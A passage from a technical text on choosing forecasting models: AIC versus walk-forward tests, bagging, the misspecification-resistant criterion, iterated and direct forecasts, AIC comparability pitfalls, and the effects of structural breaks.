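Hirano and Wright (2017), in *Forecasting with Model Uncertainty*, identified the source of the extra noise by studying regressions with weak predictors, whose true coefficients shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the sample grows. The value of b then stays the same however long the series is, so no method can be sure of finding the best model.

In this setting, the information in the data separates into two independent parts. The first is the full-sample estimates, which contain all the information about the coefficients. The second is the order in which the evidence appeared, such as whether a predictor looked useful early or late in the sample, and this order is pure noise if the process is stable. AIC depends only on the full-sample estimates, but a walk-forward test also depends on the order, so it could select either model in the earlier example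 with a Wald statistic of 9. Diebold welcomed the result in a 2017 blog post, *on inefficiency of pseudo out of sample*, as a rigorous version of his earlier, more intuitive argument against holding data back.

Hirano and Wright also considered a split-sample method, which forecasters rarely use. It selects a model by AIC on the first part of the data and estimates that model's coefficients on the second. Because the two steps use different data, the selection cannot favour coefficients that happen to overfit, but the final estimates use only part of the sample.

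The table gives average large-sample results from Hirano and Wright's *Supplement to "Forecasting with Model Uncertainty"* (2017), with values of b spread evenly between −6 and 6. Lower figures are better. One unit is σ²/n, the amount that estimating one coefficient adds to the expected squared forecast error.

| Method | One predictor | One predictor, with bagging | Three predictors | Three predictors, with bagging |
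|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every predictor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| AIC | 1.16 | 1.05 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Walk-forward | 1.75 | 1.12 | 4.54 | 3.26 |
| Split-sample | 2.43 | 1.40 | 7.05 | 3.78 |

Without bagging, AIC beats walk-forward selection, which beats the split-sample method. With 100 observations, AIC's advantage over walk-forward selection is 0.6% of the error variance for one predictor and about 1.3% for three. Keeping every predictor does better still, because most values of b in this range are large enough to justify estimating the coefficient.

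The ranking reverses when a predictor is useless. In simulations with 100 observations and a true coefficient of zero, the loss was about 0.58 for AIC, 0.53 for walk-forward selection and 0.31 for the split-sample method. AIC keeps a useless predictor exactly when its estimated coefficient is furthest from zero, which is an example of the winner's curse. Walk-forward selection keeps it more often, but with less extreme coefficients on average. The split-sample method estimates the coefficient on new data, so a lucky fit in the first half does not inflate the estimate.

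### How bagging changes the ranking

Bagging draws n observations at random from the sample, with replacement, and runs the whole selection and estimation procedure on them. It repeats this many times and averages the coefficients, counting a coefficient as zero whenever the procedure leaves its predictor out.

Bagging makes selection less abrupt. With one predictor, AIC discards an estimate with a t-ratio of 1.4 but fully keeps one with a t-ratio of 1.5. After bagging, the coefficients are about 78% and 80% of the full estimates. For the walk-forward and split-sample methods, bagging also averages over many random orderings of the data, which removes the noise caused by their order.

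Bagging therefore helps walk-forward selection much more than it helps AIC, and it can put walk-forward selection ahead. When Hirano and Wright limited b to between −3 and 3, the average loss with bagging was 0.93 for walk-forward selection and 1.01 for AIC. With three predictors, the averages were 2.84 and 3.03. The split-sample method gained most when few predictors mattered. When only one of four or more predictors had a real effect, the split-sample method with bagging beat AIC, with or without bagging, at every coefficient size they tried.

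Hirano and Wright also proposed a method that simulates the noise from the order of the observations and averages over it, without resampling the data. In large samples, this never increases the average squared error of walk-forward or split-sample selection, whereas bagging can. It doesn't improve AIC selection, which has no such noise. They suggest that it may suit dependent data especially well, since ordinary bagging treats the observations as interchangeable. With either method, a walk-forward test can no longer reproduce exactly what a forecaster knew at each date, which is one of its attractions.

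### AR(1) against ARMA(1,1) with 50 and 100 observations

Hirano and Wright's main results are for regressions in large samples. Costantini and Kunst simulated short time series from ARMA(1,1) processes with normal errors and a wide range of coefficients. For each process, they generated 1,000 series and chose between an AR(1) and an ARMA(1,1) model.

They first compared how well the models forecast when their coefficients have to be estimated. The AR(1) forecast better for a sizeable range of processes with a moving average part, even though it was the wrong model for them. The range was wider with 50 observations than with 100. A good selection method should therefore choose the AR(1) for some processes where it is not the true model.

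The walk-forward test used an expanding window over the second half of the sample. With 100 observations, it compared 48 one-step forecasts from each model, and the winner then forecast the final observation. Costantini and Kunst also tried choosing the ARMA(1,1) only if it won the test by a margin significant at the 5% level.

With 50 observations, walk-forward selection clearly did better than AIC for processes at or near an AR(1). AIC did better when the coefficients were large and the moving average part mattered, because it chose the ARMA(1,1) more often. AIC's relative performance improved with 100 observations. Both methods behaved roughly like significance tests at the 20% level, but AIC was better at identifying the series for which the larger model would help. Costantini and Kunst suggest that AIC has this advantage because it uses the whole sample.

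They did not test AICc, which might have done better with 50 observations. If both models include a constant, AICc adds a penalty of about 2.37 for the extra parameter at that length, which lowers the implied significance level from AIC's 16% to about 12%.

With 50 observations, adding a Diebold–Mariano significance test improved forecasts for processes close to an AR(1) and worsened them elsewhere. With 100 observations, the benefit nearly disappeared. Even this benefit required critical values from a bootstrap, which simulates the test's distribution under the smaller model. With the usual normal critical values, the test kept the AR(1) far too often, and so did Giacomini and White's test. Choosing models by the bootstrapped test or by AIC gave about equally accurate forecasts, but AIC is much faster to compute, so Costantini and Kunst slightly prefer it.

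### When neither candidate is the true model

In their second set of simulations, Costantini and Kunst generated data from ARMA(2,2) processes and chose between an AR(2) and an ARMA(1,1). Neither model contains the other, and because they have the same number of parameters, AIC picks the one with the higher likelihood.

With 100 observations, AIC had a lower MSFE than walk-forward selection for 35 of the 48 processes and a higher one for 8, with 5 ties. With 200 observations, it was lower for 25 and higher for 8, with 15 ties. The differences were usually below 1%. The AR(2) gave better forecasts than the ARMA(1,1) for most of the processes, and a normal Diebold–Mariano test that favoured the AR(2) did about as well as AIC. The bootstrapped test did badly with 100 observations, even when the AR(2) was true.

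Two more designs imitate economic data. The first is a threshold model of US output growth, with different equations depending on whether the economy is growing or shrinking and whether growth is rising or falling. The second generates UK inflation from a model of three related economic series. In both, the candidates are an AR and an ARMA model, with lag orders chosen using information criteria. The table shows the one-step MSFE, with the figures for output growth multiplied by 10,000.

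| Method | Output growth, 100 observations | Output growth, 200 observations | UK inflation, 100 observations | UK inflation, 200 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always AR | 1.115 | 1.037 | 0.174 | 0.183 |
| Always ARMA | 1.133 | 1.044 | 0.197 | 0.206 |
| Walk-forward | 1.113 | 1.041 | 0.183 | 0.191 |
| Walk-forward with normal Diebold–Mariano test | 1.112 | 1.038 | 0.181 | 0.183 |
| AIC | 1.131 | 1.041 | 0.177 | 0.190 |

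Walk-forward selection beat AIC by 1.6% on output growth with 100 observations, and by 2.6% for forecasts two steps ahead. The two methods tied on one-step forecasts with 200 observations. On inflation, AIC was 3.3% better with 100 observations and 0.5% better with 200. Always using the AR model was at least as good as either method in three of the four columns and only 0.2% worse than walk-forward selection in the other. A forecaster with a short series may therefore gain more from a sensible default model than from a better selection method.

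Costantini and Kunst also tried a shorter test on the output data, covering the last quarter of the sample instead of the last half. Accuracy improved slightly with 100 observations and did not change with 200. They saw little reason to prefer short tests in their other designs either.

### Information criteria against sequences of hypothesis tests

Economists often choose a model through a sequence of significance tests instead. In *Model Selection in Time Series Analysis*, Hacker and Hatemi-J (2018) compared this practice with AIC, BIC, two small-sample versions of AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation. They used each method to determine whether and how one series depends on another, choosing from 16 types of model, most with several lag lengths. For each set of true parameter values, they simulated 10,000 samples of 50 observations.

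No strategy was best for every process, so the strategies were compared by regret, which is how far a strategy falls short of the best one for a given process. The minimax rule prefers the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. The overall conclusion favours information criteria, which often did better than the sequences of tests both at finding the correct model and at prediction.

In the individual simulations, the best method depended heavily on the size of the effect. When one series depended on the current level of the other, AIC found the correct model most often for coefficients up to 0.5, and BIC did so from 0.6 upwards. AIC would have been the worst choice if the coefficient had been exactly zero. For small coefficients, BIC performed much like the sequence of 5% tests, as its implied significance level of 4.8% at this sample size would suggest.

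The testing strategies had particular trouble with two trending series that kept returning to a stable long-run relationship. When the forecaster did not know in advance whether the series had trends, these strategies hardly ever found the correct model. Cross-validation often found a relationship between unrelated series. Hacker and Hatemi-J did not include walk-forward selection, so their study supports information criteria over sequences of tests but does not show whether to hold data back.

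### What the simulations leave out

Most of these simulations use normal errors and one-step forecasts, and Costantini and Kunst always compare just two candidates. More candidates would make the winner's curse worse. The most important omission is a process whose rules change over time. Even the threshold model of output growth follows the same rules throughout, so its first 50 observations remain a fair guide to its next 50. Costantini and Kunst acknowledge Giacomini and White's argument that focusing on the later part of the sample helps when the process changes slowly, but that advantage cannot appear in their own simulations.

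Hirano and Wright ran one small simulation in which a coefficient drifted at random over 100 observations while the forecaster treated it as constant. With an error variance of 1, the MSFE at the fastest rate of drift was about 1.060 for walk-forward selection and 1.063 for AIC. Walk-forward selection was also slightly ahead at the slower rates. The gaps are tiny, but AIC had forecast better on average when coefficients were fixed, and it lost that advantage here even though the walk-forward test used an expanding window, which never discards old data.

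## Wrong models, longer horizons and AIC values that cannot be compared

In Costantini and Kunst's simulations, AIC was often a good guide for choosing between two wrong models, but mostly for forecasts one step ahead. Its penalty is derived by assuming the model is correct, and its likelihood measures how well the model forecasts one step ahead. AIC can therefore mislead forecasters when all their candidate models are wrong or when they need forecasts more than one step ahead, even if the process generating the data never changes. AIC values can also differ for reasons unrelated to model quality.

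### What estimation costs when the model is wrong

Hsu and colleagues study a short, fixed list of linear models, all of which may be wrong. Each model predicts the value h periods ahead from a vector of predictors x_t, with coefficients estimated by least squares. They prove that its MSFE is approximately

MSFE = M_h + L_h/n

M_h is the error the model would have with its best possible coefficients, so more data cannot reduce it. L_h/n is the cost of estimating those coefficients, where

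L_h = tr(R⁻¹C₀) + 2[tr(R⁻¹C₁) + … + tr(R⁻¹C_{h−1})]

Let e_t be the error of the forecast made at date t with the best coefficients. R is the expected value of x_t x_t′, and C_s is the expected value of x_t x_{t+s}′ e_t e_{t+s}.

For a correct one-step model with k coefficients and a constant error variance σ², C₀ equals σ²R and L₁ equals kσ², the value that AIC assumes. A misspecified model can have larger errors when its predictors are far from their means, which changes C₀. At longer horizons, the errors also overlap. For example, the errors of two-step forecasts made in January and February both include the March shock. The C₁ term measures the effect of this overlap.

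The overlap matters even for a correct model. If we regress each value of an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.8 on the value 12 periods earlier, the formula gives an L₁₂ of 12.3σ². An AIC computed from that regression would base its penalty for the one coefficient on the variance of the 12-step error, which is only 2.8σ², so the penalty would be less than a quarter of the right size.

When the model is wrong, L_h is no longer proportional to the number of parameters. Estimating the coefficients can add different amounts of forecast error in two models with the same number of coefficients, and it can add more in a smaller model than in a larger one.

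### A two-step example

Hsu and colleagues illustrate this with a series driven by two unrelated predictors:

y_{t+1} = z_t + w_t + ε_{t+1}

All three terms on the right are normal with variance 1. In one version, z follows an AR(1) with a coefficient of −0.25, and w follows an AR(2) with coefficients of −0.4 and −0.6. Model Z uses only z_t to forecast y, and model W uses only w_t, so both are misspecified.

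For a forecast two steps ahead, the best coefficient is −0.25 in both models, because z and w each have a correlation of −0.25 with their own next values. M₂ is 3 − 0.25² = 2.94 for both. The first term of L₂ is also 2.94 for both, but the overlap term differs:

L₂ for model Z = 2.94 + 2 × 0.06 = 3.06

L₂ for model W = 2.94 − 2 × 0.43 = 2.08

Sampling errors in neighbouring periods partly cancel in model W, so its coefficient is easier to estimate. Model W therefore forecasts better, but with 200 observations its advantage is only 0.98/200, or about 0.005, which is less than 0.2% of the MSFE.

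AIC cannot detect this advantage. The models have the same number of parameters, so AIC chooses the one that happens to fit better. With 200 observations, the difference between their average squared errors in the sample has a standard deviation of roughly 0.09, far more than the true difference of 0.005.

Which model forecasts better depends on the horizon. One step ahead, the models tie, with M₁ and L₁ both equal to 2. Three steps ahead, M₃ is 3.00 for model Z and 2.75 for model W, because w has a correlation of −0.5 with its value two periods later and z has almost none. A forecaster who compared only one-step fit would have no reason to prefer model W, which is 8% more accurate at three steps. In two other versions of the example, model Z is better at two steps and model W at three.

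### The misspecification-resistant information criterion

Hsu and colleagues propose estimating both parts of the MSFE at the horizon the forecaster needs. Their misspecification-resistant information criterion (MRIC) is

MRIC_h = σ̂²_h + (c_n/n) L̂_h

where σ̂²_h is the average squared h-step error in the sample and L̂_h is an estimate of L_h. The forecaster chooses the model with the lowest value. The multiplier c_n must grow faster than √n but more slowly than n.

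If c_n were 1, the noise in σ̂²_h would hide the difference in estimation error between the models, as it does in the example. A larger c_n makes that difference visible above the noise. In the simulations, c_n is n^0.6, or about 24 with 200 observations, so the difference of 0.005 becomes 0.12.

Under their conditions, the probability that MRIC selects the best model tends to 1, whether or not the true model is on the list. The best model is the one with the lowest M_h or, if several models tie on M_h, the one among them with the lowest L_h. If the tied models are nested, any multiplier that grows without limit but more slowly than n is enough. AIC and BIC have no such guarantee on a fixed list of wrong models.

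The table shows how often each criterion chose the better model, W, in 1,000 simulations. AIC and BIC always agree here because the models are the same size.

| Observations | AIC, two steps | Takeuchi's criterion, two steps | MRIC, two steps | AIC, three steps | MRIC, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 48.5% | 49.0% | 76.7% | 99.3% | 94.7% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% | 52.4% | 88.7% | 100% | 100% |
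| 3,000 | 49.0% | 48.9% | 93.4% | 100% | 100% |

Takeuchi's criterion replaces AIC's parameter count with a trace. In these regressions, that trace is tr(R⁻¹C₀) divided by the error variance, which covers only the first term of L_h. The criterion therefore corrects the penalty for one-step forecasts or independent observations but leaves out the overlap between longer forecasts. The first term is 2.94 for both models, so Takeuchi's criterion does no better than AIC at two steps.

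MRIC did well at two steps, but its enlarged penalty led it to choose the wrong model more often than AIC at three steps, where a wrong choice increases forecast error far more. With 200 observations, a rough calculation from the table puts MRIC's average MSFE about 0.0014 below AIC's at two steps and about 0.011 above it at three. The guarantee concerns large samples and counts every wrong choice equally, however little it reduces accuracy.

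Hsu and colleagues also tested the criteria on a monthly series of life insurance sales, choosing among autoregressions of order 1 to 15. One step ahead, the MSFE was 0.0393 for MRIC, 0.0409 for AIC and 0.0533 for BIC. Five steps ahead, it was 0.0583 for both MRIC and AIC, and 0.0815 for BIC. But each figure averages only four forecasts, so the test is weak evidence on whether MRIC is worth the extra work.

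### Iterated and direct forecasts

A 12-month forecast can be iterated or direct. An iterated forecast uses a one-month model and feeds each forecast back in as if it were data until it reaches month 12. A direct forecast uses a regression of each value on values at least 12 months earlier. With an AR(1), the iterated method raises the one-month coefficient to the 12th power, while the direct method estimates the 12-month coefficient directly from the data.

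Raising a coefficient to the 12th power magnifies any misspecification. Suppose the true process is

y_t = 0.95y_{t−1} + ε_t − 0.7ε_{t−1}

and the forecaster fits an AR(1). The correlation between neighbouring values is 0.52, so this is the one-step coefficient in a large sample. The iterated 12-step coefficient is 0.52¹², which is less than 0.001, so the forecast is almost exactly the mean. But the actual correlation at 12 steps is 0.30. A direct forecast would use that coefficient and have an MSFE about 9% lower.

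The AR(1) fails at 12 steps because its single coefficient has to capture both a lot of short-lived noise and the slow-moving component beneath it. The noise dominates the one-step fit, but only the slow component helps in forecasting 12 steps ahead.

When the AR(1) is correct, the direct method uses the data less efficiently than the iterated method. In the earlier example with a coefficient of 0.8, estimation adds 12.3σ²/n to the MSFE of the direct 12-step forecast but only 1.1σ²/n to the MSFE of the iterated forecast. With 100 observations, this makes the direct forecast's MSFE about 4% higher.

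If the model and its misspecification stay fixed as the sample grows, direct forecasts must eventually be more accurate than iterated ones, because estimation error shrinks and bias does not. González-Casasús and Schorfheide (2025), in *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs*, point out that this limit is a poor guide to ordinary samples, where estimation error and bias are often of similar size. They assume that the misspecification shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so that neither bias nor variance dominates as the sample grows. Their criterion, PC, estimates the forecast error at the required horizon and uses it to choose iterated or direct forecasts, the number of lags and the amount of shrinkage.

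In simulations of vector autoregressions, choosing by PC was only slightly worse than the standard Bayesian approach when the model was correct, and much better when it was misspecified. PC is an unbiased estimate in large samples, but it remains noisy however long the series is, because misspecification this small cannot be measured precisely.

Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, reach a similar conclusion from theory and simulations. Iterated forecasts do better when estimation error is the main concern, as in small samples and at long horizons, while direct forecasts may do better when the model's dynamics are wrong. *Ensembled Direct Multi-Step forecasting methodology with comparison on macroeconomic and financial data* (2025) cites other work that favours direct forecasts when the model is misspecified, especially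 for non-stationary series.

### Results for 170 US series

Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, tested both methods on 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002. They made walk-forward forecasts with an expanding window, starting in 1979 for most series, and re-estimated the models every month. The autoregressions had 4 lags, 12 lags, or a number from 0 to 12 that AIC or BIC selected at each forecast origin. They calculated these criteria from one-step errors for iterated forecasts and from the errors of the longer-horizon regression for direct forecasts.

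The table gives the MSFE of the direct forecast divided by that of the iterated forecast, averaged across series. Values below 1 favour the direct method.

| Lag rule | Series | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lags | All 170 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 12 lags | All 170 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| BIC | All 170 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| AIC | All 170 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
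| 4 lags | 35 price, wage and money series | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 12 lags | 35 price, wage and money series | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| BIC | 35 price, wage and money series | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| AIC | 35 price, wage and money series | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Across all series, the iterated method was on average at least as accurate as the direct method when the model had 12 lags or AIC chose the number, and its advantage grew with the horizon. At 24 months, the direct forecast's MSFE was at least 20% higher than the iterated forecast's in about a tenth of the series, whichever lag rule Marcellino and colleagues used. Direct forecasts helped mainly with prices, wages and money, and mainly when the model had few lags.

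Those exceptions resemble the AR(1) example. Marcellino and colleagues fitted ARIMA models to eight of the price and wage series for which direct forecasts helped most. The moving average terms had the same sign as the −0.7 in the example and were often larger. A short autoregression approximates such a series badly, but a longer one does much better. With 12 lags, the direct method's 13% advantage at 12 months disappeared.

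These results weaken the objection that a criterion based on one-step fit cannot choose a model for longer horizons. Iterated forecasts with lags selected by AIC had the lowest or tied for lowest average MSFE of the eight combinations at every horizon, including 24 months. For the price, wage and money series at 12 months, their MSFE averaged 0.83 times that of the iterated four-lag model, compared with 0.95 times when BIC selected the lags. BIC's heavier penalty probably removed lags that the longer forecasts needed.

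*Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) still iterates by default for its five econometric models, citing Marcellino and colleagues for the view that iteration is usually more accurate unless the model is badly misspecified. Forecasters who suspect such misspecification can compare iterated and direct forecasts in the same walk-forward test at the horizon they need.

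### When the cost of an error is not its square

With normal errors and a constant variance, AIC ranks models of the same size by their squared errors. Suppose model A misses by 2 in every period, while model B misses by 1 in nine periods out of ten and by 6 in the tenth.

| Model | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 4.5 | 1.5 |

With 100 observations and equal numbers of parameters, A's AIC is lower by 100 ln(4.5/4.0), or 11.8 points. A forecaster who cares about absolute errors should prefer B. The forecaster can re-estimate both models assuming Laplace errors, since maximising a Laplace likelihood minimises the average absolute error. Apart from a constant, AIC is then 2n ln(average absolute error) + 2k.

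The estimation method matters as well as the selection criterion. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* criticises studies that score every method on absolute error but train only their own method to minimise it. The comparison is unfair because the competing methods are trained to minimise squared error.

To decide how much to stock, the forecaster needs a point in the distribution of demand other than its centre. The bakery in the earlier example, with its losses of £3 and £1, should stock the 75th percentile, since 3/(3 + 1) is 0.75. If demand is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, that is about 107 loaves. The expected loss is then £12.70 a day, compared with £16.00 for stocking the mean.

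The shape of the distribution matters more when running out of stock is very costly. Suppose demand for a spare part follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100, and the supplier wants to run out in only 2% of periods. Using a normal model with the correct mean and standard deviation, the supplier would stock 305, but demand would exceed that in 4.7% of periods. With a long series, comparing the AIC values of a normal model and an exponential one would probably reveal the problem. But if every candidate assumes normal errors, even the one with the lowest AIC will understate the risk.

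### Comparisons that make AIC differences meaningless

AIC values depend on the units of the data. Measuring Lake Huron in centimetres instead of metres would add 2 × 155 × ln(100), or about 1,428, to the AIC of every model. The differences between models would stay the same, as long as every AIC is computed from the same observations in the same units. Several common comparisons do not meet this condition.

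AIC values can be compared only when the models are fitted to the same observations. Some software drops the first p observations when fitting an AR(p), so from 100 observations an AR(1) would use 99 and an AR(12) only 88. With an error variance of 1, each observation adds about 2.84 to AIC, so the AR(12)'s AIC would be about 31 points lower just because it uses 11 fewer observations. Fitting both models to observations 13 to 100 removes this difference.

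AIC values cannot be compared directly when models are fitted to different transformations of the data. A model of the logarithm of sales assigns densities to log sales, not to sales. To compare it with a model of sales, the forecaster must add twice the sum of the logged observations to the log model's AIC. For 100 observations with a geometric mean of 50, this adds 2 × 100 × ln(50), or about 782 points.

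AIC values cannot be compared between models that difference the series by different amounts. Differencing a monthly series once removes one observation, and seasonal differencing removes 12. The likelihood of the original series usually includes a density for those starting values, while the likelihood of the differenced series does not. auto.arima avoids this problem by fixing the amount of differencing before it compares AICc values.

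AIC values for exponential smoothing and ARIMA models may not be comparable, because software often computes their likelihoods differently. Exponential smoothing software often estimates the starting level, trend and seasonal pattern as parameters, while ARIMA software often treats the unknown starting values as random and averages over them. Simple exponential smoothing and an ARIMA(0,1,1) can therefore produce identical forecasts yet have different AIC values. A forecaster can use AICc to choose a model within each family, then compare the two chosen models in a walk-forward test.

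The short formula for AIC, n ln(RSS/n) + 2k, leaves out the constant n(1 + ln 2π). This doesn't affect comparisons if every model's AIC leaves it out, but comparing a short-formula value with a full one adds a false difference of 2.84 points per observation.

### The study of Ecuador's GDP

*Shock Covariates and Continuous Memory* (Campuzano Almeida, 2026) shows that omitting a constant can have a large effect. The study models annual growth in Ecuador's quarterly GDP from 2001 to the third quarter of 2025. It compares a SARIMA (an ARIMA model with seasonal terms) with several Volterra models, in which past growth affects current growth through a smooth curve of weights.

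The statistical software included the constant in the SARIMA's AIC, but a simple calculation from the Volterra models' residuals would omit it. With 98 observations, the constant is 278.11. Omitting it would give the basic Volterra model an AIC of 226.3, making it appear 238 points better than the SARIMA, whose AIC is 464.2. With the constant included, the Volterra model's AIC is 504.4, which is 40 points worse than the SARIMA's.

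The same fitted SARIMA model has two AIC values. The software reports 452.5, using an exact likelihood for all 99 observations. Campuzano Almeida recalculated it as 464.2 from 98 one-step errors, to match the calculation for the other models. The two values differ by almost 12 points, which would look decisive if they came from two different models.

The next table ranks the models by AIC on the common basis. The last column gives the average absolute error for the three quarters published after the sample ended. Two models also use the oil price and an index of COVID-19 restrictions.

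| Model | AIC | Root mean squared error in sample | Average absolute error on later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMA with oil and COVID-19 | 402.9 | 1.78 | 3.30 |
| SARIMA | 464.2 | 2.48 | 4.14 |
| Volterra with oil and COVID-19 | 464.7 | 2.34 | 1.30 |
| Volterra | 504.4 | 2.92 | 0.78 |
| Volterra with random weights | 508.2 | 2.95 | 1.21 |
| Volterra with random jumps | 509.1 | 2.93 | 0.77 |

The ranking almost reverses on the later data. The two SARIMA models gave the worst forecasts, although one of them used the actual oil prices for the forecast period. Growth was 5.0%, 2.1% and 2.1%, while the basic SARIMA model predicted 1.7%, −1.0% and −4.0%.

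Three preliminary figures are very little evidence, and all the forecasts came from a single origin. In an earlier test on the last 20 quarters of the sample, with parameters estimated only on previous data, the basic SARIMA had a root mean squared error of 3.2, compared with 4.6 for the basic Volterra model. The AIC ranking therefore matched the result of the larger test but not that of the smaller one, which used forecasts up to three quarters ahead.

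Campuzano Almeida attributes the SARIMA's failure largely to a missing constant in the model itself. Without it, the forecasts drift towards zero growth instead of the historical average of 3.4%. This hardly affects one-step forecasts because the estimated autoregressive coefficient is 0.98, so the latest value carries most of the information about the average. The error grows with the horizon, and an unstable seasonal term made the forecasts worse. The Volterra models include the average, so their better forecasts may be due more to that than to how they use past values.

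## How structural breaks and regime changes mislead model selection

Most of the results so far assume that the data-generating process does not change. After a structural break, a model can fit most of the sample well and still forecast badly, even if the forecaster compared only two models and had plenty of data. AIC averages the fit over the whole sample, so observations before the break count as much as recent ones. A walk-forward test can focus on recent data, but only if it starts late enough.

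### A predictor that stops working

Suppose a forecaster has 100 observations of

y_t = β_t x_t + ε_t

where x_t is a predictor known in advance, and x and ε are independent normal variables with variance 1. The coefficient β is 0.5 for the first 80 observations and 0 for the last 20. The forecaster does not know this and must decide whether to include x.

A regression on all 100 observations estimates the average coefficient, which is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The expected sums of squared errors, ignoring estimation error, are:

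| Model | First 80 observations | Last 20 observations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the predictor | 80 × (1 + 0.1²) = 80.8 | 20 × (1 + 0.4²) = 23.2 | 104 |
| Without it | 80 × (1 + 0.5²) = 100 | 20 × 1 = 20 | 120 |

Including the predictor therefore changes AIC by

100 ln(104/120) + 2 = −14.3 + 2 = −12.3

and AIC favours it by about 12 points. But the true coefficient is now zero, so the future MSFE is 1 + 0.4² = 1.16 with the predictor and 1.00 without it. The winner's curse can also make a model fit well and forecast badly, but it plays no part here because the calculation leaves out overfitting.

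To see what a walk-forward test would choose, we need the expected error at each origin. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, derive a formula for a regression with one predictor. If the estimation window has v observations, of which v₁ come from before the break, and the coefficient changed by d, then with both variances equal to 1

MSFE = 1 + d² × v₁(v₁ + 2)/(v(v + 2)) + 1/(v − 2)

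The middle term is the squared bias from the old data, and the last is the estimation error. The table gives the formula's results for two test periods and two estimation windows.

| Forecasts scored | Estimation window | MSFE with the predictor | MSFE without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 50 observations | Expanding | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Last 50 observations | Rolling, 20 observations | 1.09 | 1.15 |
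| Last 20 observations | Expanding | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Last 20 observations | Rolling, 20 observations | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| Next observation | Expanding | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Next observation | Rolling, 20 observations | 1.06 | 1.00 |

The test over the last 50 observations keeps the predictor, as AIC does, because 30 of the test's forecasts come from before the break. The test over the last 20 drops it because all of those forecasts come after the break. With an expanding window, the test keeps the predictor on average if the test covers at least 39 observations.

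A rolling estimation window leaves both decisions unchanged, but the wrong one increases forecast error less. By the end of the sample, the window contains only data from after the break, so the estimated coefficient is close to zero and the useless predictor adds 0.06 to the MSFE instead of 0.17.

These are averages, and individual samples vary. By a rough normal approximation, the 50-observation test would drop the predictor in about a third of samples, and the 20-observation test would keep it in about a sixth of samples. AIC would drop it in about 1%. Pesaran and Timmermann describe the same dilemma in choosing the length of the evaluation period. A long period can rank methods that did well early in the sample above those that do better near its end, while a short one makes the ranking too noisy.

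AIC can also exclude a predictor that has only recently become useful. If the coefficient were 0 for 80 observations and 0.5 for the last 20, its full-sample average would be 0.1, and AIC would leave the predictor out in about two-thirds of samples. Including it would not help much unless the forecaster also shortened the estimation window. The MSFE would be 1.25 without the predictor, 1.17 with its coefficient estimated on all the data, and 1.06 with the coefficient estimated on the last 20 observations.

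### No guarantee for either method

Kilian and Inoue call both information criteria and out-of-sample selection inadmissible when the models ignore a structural change, because either method may choose a model with a higher mean squared forecast error than the best candidate. This result does not establish how often that happens or which method does worse, so it is no reason to switch from one to the other.

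Clark and McCracken (2002), in *Forecast-based model selection in the presence of structural breaks*, studied the same problem for model selection based on forecasts. Pesaran and Timmermann found in their own simulations that forecast accuracy depended heavily on when the break occurred, and they note that later work by Clark and McCracken is consistent with this. Timing also matters in the 80/20 example, where a test over the last 50 observations would have dropped the predictor if the coefficient had fallen to zero after observation 50 instead of 80.

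### How a shift in the mean looks like persistence

A break can also change the number of lags that AIC selects. Suppose a series is pure noise with variance 1 around a mean that rises by 2 halfway through the sample. Values are mostly below the overall average in the first half and mostly above it in the second. Neighbouring values therefore tend to be on the same side of the average, which looks like persistence.

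If the mean rises by d after a fraction τ of the sample, the sample autocorrelation at short lags is approximately

τ(1 − τ)d² / (1 + τ(1 − τ)d²)

which is 0.5 in this example. An AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.5 would have autocorrelations of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 at the first three lags. Here they stay close to 0.5, so each further lag improves the fit a little more.

The next table shows how this affects model selection with 100 observations. The AIC and BIC values omit a constant, and all the figures exclude the error from estimating the coefficients.

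| Lags | AIC | BIC | MSFE for the next observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 46.5 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 35.4 | 40.6 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 32.1 | 40.0 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 31.2 | 41.6 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 31.5 | 44.5 | 1.17 |

AIC selects four lags and BIC three, although no lag has predictive value within either half of the sample. The choice is still sensible for a forecaster who fits an autoregression to the whole sample. Four lags with similar coefficients work like a moving average of recent values, which follows the new mean much better than the full-sample average does. But the average of the last 50 observations would do even better, with an MSFE of 1.02.

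When a model ignores a shift in the level of a series, AIC tends to select too many lags, and more so in longer series. The gain in log-likelihood from each useful extra lag grows in proportion to the number of observations, while AIC's penalty stays at 2 per lag. If AIC selects a surprisingly long autoregression, the forecaster should plot the series and look for a shift in its level.

### How much old data to use

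Even when a forecaster knows the date of a break, discarding everything before it is not always best. Take 80 observations before a shift in the mean and 20 after it, with a noise variance of 1 and a shift of d. The average of the last 20 observations is unbiased, and its variance is 1/20. The average of all 100 has a variance of only 1/100, but 80% of its data come from the old mean, so its bias is 0.8d. Using all the data is better if

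0.64d² + 0.01 < 0.05

which means that d must be below 0.25, or a quarter of a standard deviation.

A weighted average of the two estimates can beat both. If the forecaster knew the size of the shift, the best weight on the full-sample average would be 1/(1 + 16d²). The table shows how much each method adds to the noise variance of 1.

| Shift, in standard deviations | All 100 observations | Last 20 observations | Best combination |
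|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.016 | 0.050 | 0.016 |
| 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| 0.50 | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.042 |
| 1.00 | 0.650 | 0.050 | 0.048 |

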